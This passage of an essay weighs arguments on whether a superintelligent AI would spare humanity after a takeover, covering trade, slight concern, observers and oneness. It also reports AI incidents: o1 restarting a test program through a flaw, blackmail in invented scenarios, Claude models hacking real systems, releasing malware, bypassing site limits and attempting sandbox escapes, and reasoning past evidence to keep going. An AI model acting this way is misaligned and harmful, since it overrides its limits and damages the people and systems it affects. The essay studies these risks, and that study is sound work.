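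Arnault was an awkward example because, as one commenter pointed out, he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for others would have been right. Another commenter thought that we would be asking to keep something we already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for cash. Yudkowsky's reply is that Arnault gives to causes he cares about. If he gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. The objections give good reason to think that a rich mind with some generosity might help us, but the argument from abundance was supposed to work without any generosity.

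The argument could also hold if the AI wanted only a few gigawatts and left the rest of the sunlight alone. Yudkowsky answers that if a company like OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel, it would count that as a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence that a system will want unlimited resources, since o1 was persistent about one task that it could finish.

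### Earth is where it starts

Nearly everything a new superintelligence has, including its chips, factories and power stations, will be on Earth. What it gives up by sparing us should therefore be compared with Earth's resources, not the Sun's total output. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that burning the biosphere for fuel could speed up the AI's early growth. He recalls, but has not rechecked, that a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. A faster start would let the AI reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

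An AI can mine the asteroids and use Earth as well, so leaving Earth doesn't remove the problem. Soares says that an indifferent AI would consider only whether it could get more energy from the biosphere than it used to extract it. Kornetzke's eight billion "territorial primates" would add to the energy it needed, and they might make an attack not worthwhile for an AI only slightly stronger than we are. They would matter less to an AI that could easily overpower them, and not at all to one that ruined the climate without attacking anyone.

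An AI that left would also leave behind a species that had just shown it could build a superintelligence. Soares thinks it would get rid of us so that we couldn't build a rival. One commenter replied that it could instead assign several superintelligent police to every human, using a trivial share of its resources. That seems right for a very powerful AI, though living under such policing would be bleak.

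The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, guessed that by sparing us an AI would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. The largest part of that loss would come from the delay from keeping Earth habitable while industry grew, which he thought would be closer to a month than a year. If the resources within reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose one part in 120 billion of them.

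This assumes that the AI has no rivals. Suppose two AIs are fighting for control and each doubles its industry every month. If one loses a month by protecting Earth, it will be half the size of the other from then on and have a third of the total instead of half. It would then lose a sixth of everything by sparing us, rather than one part in 120 billion. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He also thinks a fairly weak AI might kill many people to win, and an impatient one might refuse to wait the month.

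Sparing us would use few of an AI's resources once it has taken control and has no need to hurry, but our survival could be decided well before then.

### What trade guarantees

Other optimists expect a superintelligence to keep us alive because we would be useful. They often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's explanation of how two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

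*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules, while an AI can make a hamburger with 5 joules and a video with 20. The person wants two hamburgers and the AI wants one video. Without trade, the person uses 20,000 joules and the AI uses 20. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules and the AI uses 10. Each uses half as much energy as before, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

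The swap works because the AI has to give up four hamburgers to make a video, while the person gives up only one. Both are better off if the AI gives the person between one and four hamburgers for a video. It won't give more than four, however hard the person worked on the video or however hungry they are, because it can make its own by giving up only four.

The theory doesn't ensure that this maximum is enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. Wages in that economy converge to what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere.

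Suppose an AI can do a person's daily work with resources worth 0.1 kilowatt-hours of electricity. No employer will pay the person more than that. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so the wage buys at most about 4% of the energy the worker needs to stay alive, even if food costs no more than electricity. People and AI would still gain from every trade, but the people would starve unless they had something else to live on.

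Horses went through a mild version of this. They could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. The number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide and by 90% in Europe since 1890, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*. People keep many of the remaining horses for pleasure.

Barnett (2025) notes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that two centuries of automation raised average wages, which is why most economists expect machines to create at least as many opportunities as they destroy. But those machines left plenty of work that only people could do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people may still be needed for some physical work for a long time, since seeing, moving and handling objects can take far more computation than mathematics. If so, an AI that needed people for that work would have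 a strong reason to keep them alive, though the reason would weaken as it built better robots.

Defenders of the trade argument concede much of this. The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* predicts that people will keep finding profitable work alongside AI, but acknowledges that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them enough to eat. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse under full automation but most people to become much richer, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. A shareholder who earns no wages can live very well, as long as everyone, including the AIs, respects her ownership.

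### Why it would trade and not take

The theory of comparative advantage assumes that trading partners respect each other's property. In Ricardo's example, which *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* revisits, Portugal can buy England's cloth but has no way to take England's fields.

In the hamburger example, an AI that can take things gains far more from theft than from trade. Each swap saves it 10 joules, while taking the 10,000 joules that the person used to make the video would give it enough energy to make 500 videos. If the AI lost only the trade when a theft failed, it should attempt one whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand.

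The threat of punishment can make trade the better choice for the AI. If the AI has an even chance of success, the penalty for failure has to be about a million joules. If it is 99.9% sure of success, the penalty has to be about a billion joules. As an AI grew stronger, we would have to threaten it with larger and larger penalties to make it prefer trade, and we would be less able to carry out the threat.

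Strong countries usually trade with weak ones instead of invading them, but their reasons may not apply to a superintelligence. Much of a country's wealth lies in the skills of its people and in infrastructure that a war would damage. Governments also have to worry about other powers and their own voters. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the European conquest of the Americas, where the settlers often wanted the land more than anything its inhabitants could sell them.

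Kornetzke's partnership between plants and fungi has the same weakness, because it lasts only while neither partner can easily replace the other. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to eventually be able to rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner. People could try to make trade safer before then. The philosopher Will MacAskill told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that we should train AIs to be very averse to risk, pay them for their work and build institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. An AI that strongly preferred a safe wage to a gamble on taking everything would be much easier to deter, but somebody has to train it to have that preference.

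### Would a slight concern be enough?

The best reply to Yudkowsky drops the assumption that the AI cares about nothing we need. If sparing us takes a billionth of its resources, it needs to care about us only a billionth as much as about everything else. Christiano thinks it is fairly likely that an AI will care that much, and the researcher Carl Shulman agreed with nearly all of his argument.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is only about $100, and that we spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on avoiding harm to people we mostly don't care about, and on respecting gods we are fairly sure don't exist. We also care a little about what weaker creatures want for themselves. Since humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have been able to examine, and humans care in this way, he finds it strange to be nearly certain that AIs won't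 care at all.

He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which would give concern for us more chances to appear. Suppose an AI has 1,000 minor, independent tastes, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of favouring the survival of whoever is already around. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each has a one in a million chance, that falls to about 0.1%. Nobody knows which of these odds is closer to the truth, and much of the disagreement is about that.

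In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call the right kind of concern "a narrow target" and doubt that it would appear by chance. An AI that cared slightly about free people getting what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences could also interfere. Many humans want to preserve nature but would gladly remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to change them.

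Christiano answers that ordinarily kind people correct their mistakes. If you try to help someone and they are horrified, you stop and try something else, which you can do without a complete theory of what is good for them. This is a strong reply to the stranger examples, because an AI that cared what we wanted would notice our objections. It is weaker against an AI that slowly changed what we wanted, so that we never objected. During the exchange, Soares became somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them.

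A commenter on Soares's post suggests that a general reluctance to trample on beings that already exist might be easier to get right than other types of concern. An AI with this reluctance would have no wish to create humans if there were none, and it would treat intelligent octopuses as it treats us. It wouldn't need to understand human happiness, because its main duty would be to leave us alone, but it would still have to accept a month's delay to spare us.

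An AI with only slight concern for humans might give up a little sunlight for us but not do more. If other AIs were already taking Earth apart, keeping people alive would mean building them a new habitat with air and food. Christiano also recognises that an AI might instead slightly dislike humans. Since so few resources depend on whether it spares us, that dislike could be enough to decide the choice against us.

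He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%. Another participant, Ryan, first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that we might survive, but they think it "overwhelmingly more likely" that everyone dies. The post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) called the dispute "unresolved".

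Christiano has the stronger argument about how confident we can be. The other side's case requires nearly every plausible AI to give us less than a billionth of its concern, or to care about us in a way that would be ruinous, and nobody understands how minds acquire minor preferences well enough to be sure of that. But he is defending only a fair chance of survival, and an AI that gave us a billionth of its concern might keep us alive on one planet while it decided everything else.

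### The possibility of being watched

An AI with no concern for us might spare us to impress somebody else. Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) makes this case in a letter to future AIs, a revision of a 2023 letter by James Miller, Häggström and others. The AI might be in a simulation that its designers built to test it. It might one day meet aliens or other AIs who would hesitate to deal with something that had destroyed its makers. It might also want to set an example for the AIs it creates.

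Christiano adds that humans could bargain in this way on purpose. If we survive and prosper, we could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated us, and reward those that behave kindly. A real AI that had defeated us couldn't be certain it wasn't simulated.

Sparing us would use so little of the AI's resources that even a small chance of being watched might be reason enough to do it. If an observer would reward mercy with 1% of the AI's resources, and sparing us takes half a billionth of them, the AI should spare us whenever it thinks the chance of such an observer is above one in 20 million. But the same calculation applies to an observer who would reward the AI for killing us, such as a civilisation of machines that considers biological life a waste of energy. The argument therefore works only if merciful observers are more likely or more generous than hostile ones. Those who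 create AIs generally want to survive them, which is some reason to expect this, but not a strong one.

An observer might also not care how the AI treated us. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one person argued that killing humanity would mark an AI as a traitor in the eyes of other AIs. Another replied that other AIs would see humans as a type of rock, and nobody negotiates with rocks. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store our brain states and sell them to aliens, which would not require keeping anyone alive.

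## Would it see that all minds are one?

An AI that regarded us as part of itself would have reason to spare us even if no one were watching. Mystics in many traditions, and a few philosophers, hold that the boundary between one self and another is an illusion. If they are right, a superintelligence should recognize this, and it would then have as little reason to hurt a stranger as you have to hurt your own hand.

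A related argument holds that great intelligence would include empathy. To predict people really well, a superintelligence would have to know what fear and pain are like for them, and perhaps nobody can fully know that without feeling it too. If it felt our pain, it would want that pain to stop.

The philosopher David Pearce (2019) defends a version of both in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* He thinks evolution gave each of us an "egocentric delusion", the sense that the world centres on oneself, because it helped our ancestors reproduce. He regards it as an intellectual mistake as well as a moral failing. Other people's pain is as real as yours, so if you barely register it, your picture of the world is inaccurate. He models a better mind on mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which someone who sees another person's cheek being stroked feels the stroke on her own. A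 "full-spectrum" superintelligence would understand every creature's feelings in something like this way, and Pearce says it could not wantonly hurt anyone whose pain it felt as its own.

This argument has an advantage over the argument from moral truth in that it doesn't need moral internalism, because pain usually motivates whoever feels it, whatever they think about right and wrong.

### What Parfit's argument supports

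The boldest version of the unity argument relies on open individualism, the view that everyone is the same subject of experience. The philosopher Daniel Kolak coined the term. If the view is true, you and a stranger are one subject living two lives, without remembering either while living the other. In a comment under Pearce's essay, a writer called algekalipso argues that a rational superintelligence would reject the ordinary view that each of us is a separate subject, and would therefore aim for the wellbeing of all sentient life. Open individualism is a minority view and hard to test, because you don't feel other people's pain whether it is true or not.

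Derek Parfit made a more modest and much more influential case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and two people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, because they are two people, and nothing makes one of them you rather than the other. So, strictly speaking, you no longer exist. Yet this seems much less bad than ordinary death, since everything you cared about preserving continues in both people. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. This continuation comes in degrees and weakens over a lifetime.

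Parfit found this liberating. He wrote that he had become less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people's. His argument does give a selfish person a reason to doubt that the division between his own future and everyone else's is as deep as he assumed.

But Parfit's argument doesn't show that all minds are one. You share hardly any memories or intentions with a stranger, so by his standard you are much less connected to her than to yourself in old age. The argument also doesn't settle whether you should care more about others or less about yourself. If you care about your own future at strength 10 and a stranger's at strength 1, you could close the gap by raising the 1 or lowering the 10. Parfit himself took seriously the claim that, if he was right, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures.

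The lesson may have even less effect on a machine. The sand-counting AI wants to survive only so that it can go on counting. If it learned that its self was an illusion, it would have no selfishness to give up, and it would still want to count sand. Human fanatics can be selfless in the same way.

### How a single self would treat its parts

Even if open individualism is true and a superintelligence knows it, we can't tell how it would treat us. People who identify with their whole bodies still have an inflamed appendix removed, and they diet without concern for their fat cells. People also neglect themselves. A smoker may keep smoking without doubting that he is the one who will get lung disease.

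The idea that all minds are one could even remove a protection against sacrificing one person for another. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense for me to endure the dentist's drill today so that I can eat in comfort next month, but it is not obviously fair to make you endure it for my comfort. If you and I are the same subject, that objection disappears, and a superintelligence could trade one life against another as freely as we trade one day of our own lives against another. Killing would also look less serious, since the one subject would go on living in everyone else. An AI that replaced eight billion people with 800 billion happier digital minds could think of it as giving up one mediocre year for a hundred good ones.

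Pearce himself thinks a benevolent superintelligence would be no more "human-friendly" than "Aryan-friendly", and he doubts it would want meat-eating "killer apes" like us to continue in our present form. It might instead rebuild a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". He doesn't consider this wanton harm, but many people would at least want to be asked first. His superintelligence would care about sentient beings, but it remains doubtful that this would be good for people.

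### Buddhist designs for AI

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) connects care and intelligence without relying on a single cosmic subject. The group, which includes the biologist Michael Levin, defines stress as the gap between an agent's present state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. The paper compares agents by the size of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium can manage the sugar around it, a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, and a human can work for things beyond her own lifetime. An agent that takes on the stress of others has to pursue larger goals, so its intelligence grows. The group therefore recommends the Bodhisattva's vow, to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a design principle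 for AI.

These definitions guarantee some link between care and intelligence, but "care" here means concern for any gap between how things are and how the agent wants them. A paperclip maximiser cares a great deal in this sense. Also, the fact that care leads to greater intelligence doesn't imply that greater intelligence leads to care. Someone trying to relieve everyone's suffering needs enormous goals, but so does an emperor who wants to rule a continent for a thousand years.

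Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose building four Buddhist-inspired principles into AI. Mindfulness is continuous awareness of one's own inner processes. Emptiness is recognizing that goals and beliefs are provisional. Non-duality dissolves the strict boundary between self and other, and boundless care is concern for the flourishing of all beings. They argue that insight into non-duality "logically equates the suffering of others to the suffering of oneself".

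Yet the same paper adds care as a separate principle, because emptiness and non-duality "may not alone ensure benevolent motivations". It also warns of "cold wisdom", which is grasping these truths as concepts without becoming compassionate. This is a significant concession from people who think the insights are true and valuable. Their programme may be worth trying, but it relies on designing AI to be kind.

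Emptiness could even work against kindness. In the paper's mathematics, an agent weighs each possibility s in proportion to

p(o | s) × p(s)^α,

where p(o | s) is how well s fits what the agent observes and p(s) is how strongly it leaned towards s beforehand. Lowering α makes it hold its earlier leanings more lightly. The paper treats goals as leanings about how to act. Suppose an agent leans 0.9 towards acting kindly and 0.1 towards acting callously, and it observes nothing that bears on the choice. With α at 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1. With α at 0.5, they fall to 3 to 1, so the leaning towards kindness drops to 0.75. The loosening that would help a machine let go of paperclips would also help it let go of people.

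### Meditation and generosity

If losing the sense of self made people kind, we should see some evidence of it in meditators. Christina Luberto and colleagues (2018) pooled 26 studies with 1,714 participants and found that meditation improved empathy, compassion and helpful behaviour by about 0.4 standard deviations, which puts the average meditator ahead of roughly 66% of the comparison group. But most of the studies used meditations that directly cultivate kindness, so they provide little evidence about what losing the sense of self does on its own.

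Ute Kreplin and colleagues (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, found effects on compassion and empathy but none on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connectedness. Compassion rose only when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, and only compared with people who did nothing, not with people who did some other activity. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that non-dual insights are hard to trigger in a laboratory, that there is little direct evidence of what people do after them, and that a "sinister guru" can misuse them.

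Shaun Nichols and colleagues came closer to testing Parfit's idea in *Death and the Self* (2018). They questioned Hindus, Westerners, lay Buddhists and Tibetan monastics, and expected that those who denied a lasting self would fear death less and be more generous. The monastics denied it most strongly, but they feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up part of their own lives to save someone else's. The choices were imagined, and believing a doctrine may differ from having the experience it describes, but people can sincerely deny a lasting self and still go on protecting themselves.

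### Modelling pain, sharing it and wanting to relieve it

The argument from empathy conflates three things that don't always occur together. A mind can model another person's feeling, which means representing it well enough to predict what that person will do. It can share the feeling, as a mirror-touch synaesthete does. And it can want to relieve the feeling for the other person's sake.

A superintelligence could model another mind without sharing its experiences. One commenter on Pearce's essay, G Gordon Worley III, pointed out that the argument assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by reusing the machinery it uses to model itself. It might instead have separate machinery for modelling others, or be so unlike us that it could learn nothing about our reactions from its own.

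Sharing someone's pain doesn't guarantee wanting to relieve it. Someone who can't bear to see a starving child on television may donate, or may change the channel. A superintelligence that found our pain unpleasant could switch off the part of itself that felt it, or get rid of the people in pain. If it felt everything that everyone feels, it would also feel a bully's pleasure and the hatred on both sides of a war, and it would still have to decide which feelings to act on. Pearce himself expects that mutual mind-reading would wreck most human relationships, because so many of our thoughts are unkind.

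In *Why superintelligence is necessarily empathetic*, Aaron White argues that modelling people would lead a superintelligence to be kind, without assuming that the machine feels anything. He says the best way to predict a complicated agent in new situations is to simulate how it thinks, which he regards as the core of human empathy. A con artist needs to predict his victims only while he is cheating them, so a partial model is enough. A superintelligence would need to predict people everywhere, so its model would have to include their suffering in full detail. White then argues that it would be incoherent for the machine to treat suffering as an important cause of events in its model of the world but give it no weight in its decisions.

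The incoherence disappears once we separate the weight suffering has in the machine's predictions from the weight it has in its goals. Suffering can matter a great deal to the predictions, because frightened people run, fight and call for help, even though the machine values only paperclips. Similarly, a general who studies enemy soldiers' fear in order to increase it gives that fear a lot of weight in his decisions, and his plans are still coherent.

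White admits that a machine could model suffering without caring about it, just as a chess grandmaster can understand an opponent's strategy without helping her win. He thinks several pressures would help to close this gap. One comes from Conant and Ashby's theorem that, in his summary, every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. He infers that a machine controlling a world full of minds would absorb their concerns into its own goals, because keeping its model and goals separate uses computing power. But a good pest controller has an excellent model of rats without coming to want what they want. Keeping a simple goal such as counting sand separate would also take almost no computing power, far less than looking after eight billion people.

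### Claude's conversations about oneness

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no set task, 90 to 100% of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the copies' own existence. The copies then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or stretches of blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations Anthropic analysed, an average of about 96 times in each. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had not trained the model to do this.

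Some people took this as a hint about what intelligence leads to. Mindplex's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* suggests that any community of advanced AIs with enough freedom to reflect might "naturally tend toward" something like enlightenment.

A simpler explanation is that small tendencies build up. In *Claude Finds God*, the interviewer of Bowman and Fish described this as a kind of feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, in which repeated copying usually turns a picture into a grotesque racial caricature. Nobody thinks those caricatures reveal a deep truth. If each reply in a friendly conversation is 10% more rapturous than the one before, the rapture grows about 17-fold over 30 replies. The models were also trained on plenty of mystical writing, which supplies the vocabulary.

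The drift also depended on the set-up. When Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual exploration. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from several developers described experiences of their own when prompted to keep attending to their own processing. Prompts that only introduced the topic of consciousness did not have this effect, so the models were not just repeating a word from the prompt. But even if a model's report of experience is true, it doesn't show that the model cares about anyone else.

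Models can also start talking about unity after making harmful plans. The models entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave them particular tasks or roles, some harmful. In one test, Claude began by planning a hidden network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended by writing "The gateless gate stands open." Claude never retracts the plan in the excerpts that Anthropic published, though an optimist could say that the drift drew it away from the plan.

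Later models make the prophecy look weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 had ended in the bliss state, compared with none between models from the 4.5 generation onward. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 most often shrank to single emoji, and 55% of those between copies of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview ended in circular discussion of their inability to stop. If greater intelligence revealed that all is one, more capable models should reach that conclusion more often. Changes in training could have hidden such a trend, but that would mean training affects what the models say more than intelligence does.

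The optimists' best evidence comes from *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026). Copies of six models from six developers exchanged 60 messages, and several reached the bliss state. The researchers then measured how safely the models answered prompts, including requests for hazardous scientific information. Conversation in general made the answers safer, and the bliss state was associated with the best-aligned answers overall. A 171-word prompt based on the four contemplative principles also improved safety. In an earlier pilot by Laukkonen and colleagues, another AI scored the safety of GPT-4o's answers to 100 test prompts, and most contemplative prompts raised the scores.

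These results show how models respond to requests, so they are stronger evidence than talk of oneness. But a prompt or conversation affects a model only while it is in the model's context, and another prompt can push the model the other way. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told models that they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes, the models rated the world as less good and less safe, but more alive. Declining to explain how to make a poison is also a much easier test than giving up something the system wants for itself.

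### If the AI feels nothing

Pearce's argument applies only to minds that feel, and he doesn't expect digital computers to be among them. Pearce (2012) calls them "invincibly ignorant zombies" that can never wake up. In his view, an unconscious superintelligence might fill the universe with bliss or agony without knowing the difference. Algekalipso agrees that such a machine could still take over the world. *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* proposes biologically enhancing humans to cure our lack of empathy. So if Pearce is right about computers, his argument gives no reason to expect benevolence from the machines that AI companies are building.

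Many philosophers disagree with him about computers, and a digital mind might turn out to feel a great deal. If it doesn't, the only arguments left are those that don't depend on feeling, such as White's, which fails for other reasons. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a machine could behave compassionately without experiencing compassion if developers built it to treat other beings' distress as an error of its own that it must correct. That might protect people very well, but developers would have to build it in, because an unconscious machine has no concern about its own pain to extend to others and no illusion of a separate self to see through.

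## Will it be kind because it learned from us?

If a machine picked up compassion from human writing, nobody would need to build it in. The success of chatbots has helped this argument more than it has helped any other. Developers train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people, including advice columns, apologies, bedtime stories and moral philosophy. The resulting models are mostly polite and helpful, and they seem to behave better as they improve. A superintelligence descended from them should therefore care about us too.

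The forum essay *love at the end of all things* accepts that the orthogonality thesis is "technically true". But it argues that agents built from large language models (LLMs) have turned out very differently from what older theories of AI suggested, and that Yudkowsky and others haven't changed their minds in response. Goertzel thinks intelligence and values are deeply intertwined, and says "we even see it in LLMs already, to a limited extent". He adds that developers can influence a model's behaviour through training, which "hints that value learning is tractable".

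Goertzel's remark about training is a good reason for hope, but it counts against the idea that intelligence determines a model's values, since developers can change those values. He also doesn't expect bigger language models to reach human-level general intelligence, and he is building his own system, Hyperon, with a different design. Good conduct in chatbots is therefore only indirect evidence of how the machines he has in mind would behave.

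This argument has an advantage over those from moral truth, curiosity and oneness, because kindness learned from people is already about people. It still needs evidence that a model has acquired kindness as a goal, and that this goal would outweigh others in a system with far more power.

### Larger models judge more as people do

The best measurements of moral agreement use the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid a collision. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put thousands of such dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the ages of the people, how many there were and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how strongly each factor swayed each model, which gives a list of nine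 numbers, and then measured the distance D between that list and the human one. The distance shrank as the size of the model, S, grew:

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to human judgement, and a model a thousand times larger is about twice as close. Size explained about half of the variation between models, and larger models stayed closer to this trend. Models that reason at length before answering came closer to human judgement than those that don't, especially among small models. Ahmad and Takemoto's *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) had found the same link with size among the open-source models in its set of 52.

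This is good evidence for the insight premise, because developers probably didn't train many of these models on collision dilemmas and the agreement appears across several model families. But a model can match people closely without being good. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness, so a perfect match would reproduce any prejudice people have about those. The human answers also came mostly from Western countries.

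A model that chooses whom a car should hit in a questionnaire shows moral competence, but a con artist can have that without being kind. Takemoto also mostly tested models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, because other models often give unreliable answers, so the results can't show how a model's size would affect its choices without that training.

### How the models behaved in 2026

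Laboratories also test how models act when they have a job to do, and some results are encouraging. Anthropic found that leading models would resort to blackmail in certain invented scenarios, but it now says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog have since described other failures in AI agents, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

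In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software to the public, and 15 real systems installed it.

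Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to see that the evidence pointed to a real system. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", which means reading the evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

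The incidents show that a system can know a great deal about right and wrong and still give other people's interests too little weight when those interests get in the way of a task, which is a failure of the priority premise. They don't show hostility. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they did, and Claude Opus 4.7 became much less willing to attack when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

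In July, Anthropic noted that only the most recent of the models involved recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. This good behaviour was probably luck, although it at first looked like progress. When researchers later reran the same model many times from that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the runs.

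A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on what it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

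OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. People who only chat with AI rarely see failures like these. If developers also hold back the models that behave worst in pre-release tests, the public meets only the ones that passed and may think good behaviour comes more easily than it does.

After the break-ins, Anthropic built simulated exercises to compare its models. In one, the model had to find hidden information that it could reach only by going outside the task's limits. Others tested whether a model would try to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

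| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results support the optimists, since escape attempts have become much rarer and the most capable model, Mythos 5.1, made none. Harmful acts show no such trend, since Mythos 5.1 committed them more often than Opus 4.6 did, though far less often than Mythos 5.

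These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the AI system running the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

### Human data, deliberate training or capability?

Better conduct in newer models could have at least three causes. If human writing makes models kind, changing the writing they learn from should change their conduct. If deliberate training makes them kind, two copies of one model should behave differently after developers train them differently. If capability makes them kind, stronger models should behave better even when their training is otherwise the same. Comparing last year's model with this year's can't separate these causes, because the new model usually differs in all three ways.

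The clearest evidence comes from comparing versions of one model. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of exercises that teach appropriate limits. Some gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting failure. Researchers then scored each version for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The partly trained version averaged about 5.2, the copy given the extra exercises averaged 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

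Before the release, Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises. It chose to release a version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because Anthropic suspected the exercises had made the model lazy. It now considers that choice a mistake.

In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, none of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. Both versions of Opus 4.8 started from the same human writing, so the difference in their conduct must have come from what developers did afterwards.

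Human writing also shapes how a model behaves, but not always toward kindness. According to Gulf News, Anthropic believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. Human writing includes the diaries of nurses and the speeches of tyrants. A model has to learn the patterns in both to predict what comes next, so it learns what it would need for kindness and for much else.

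Models can also pick up traits from data with no visible moral content. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on lists of numbers written by a badly behaved model. The training could make the new model misbehave too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with nasty associations, such as 666. As developers train more systems on the output of other systems, it becomes less accurate to say that AI learns its values from people.

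Greater capability seems to improve moral judgement, as Takemoto found, but its effect on conduct is harder to detect. A better test would be to train small and large models on the same text, give them the same modest training in good behaviour, and then put them in situations that neither had met. Until someone does that on a large scale, the evidence suggests that today's models are kind mostly because their developers trained them to be, building on what the models had learned from human writing.

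### How narrow training spreads

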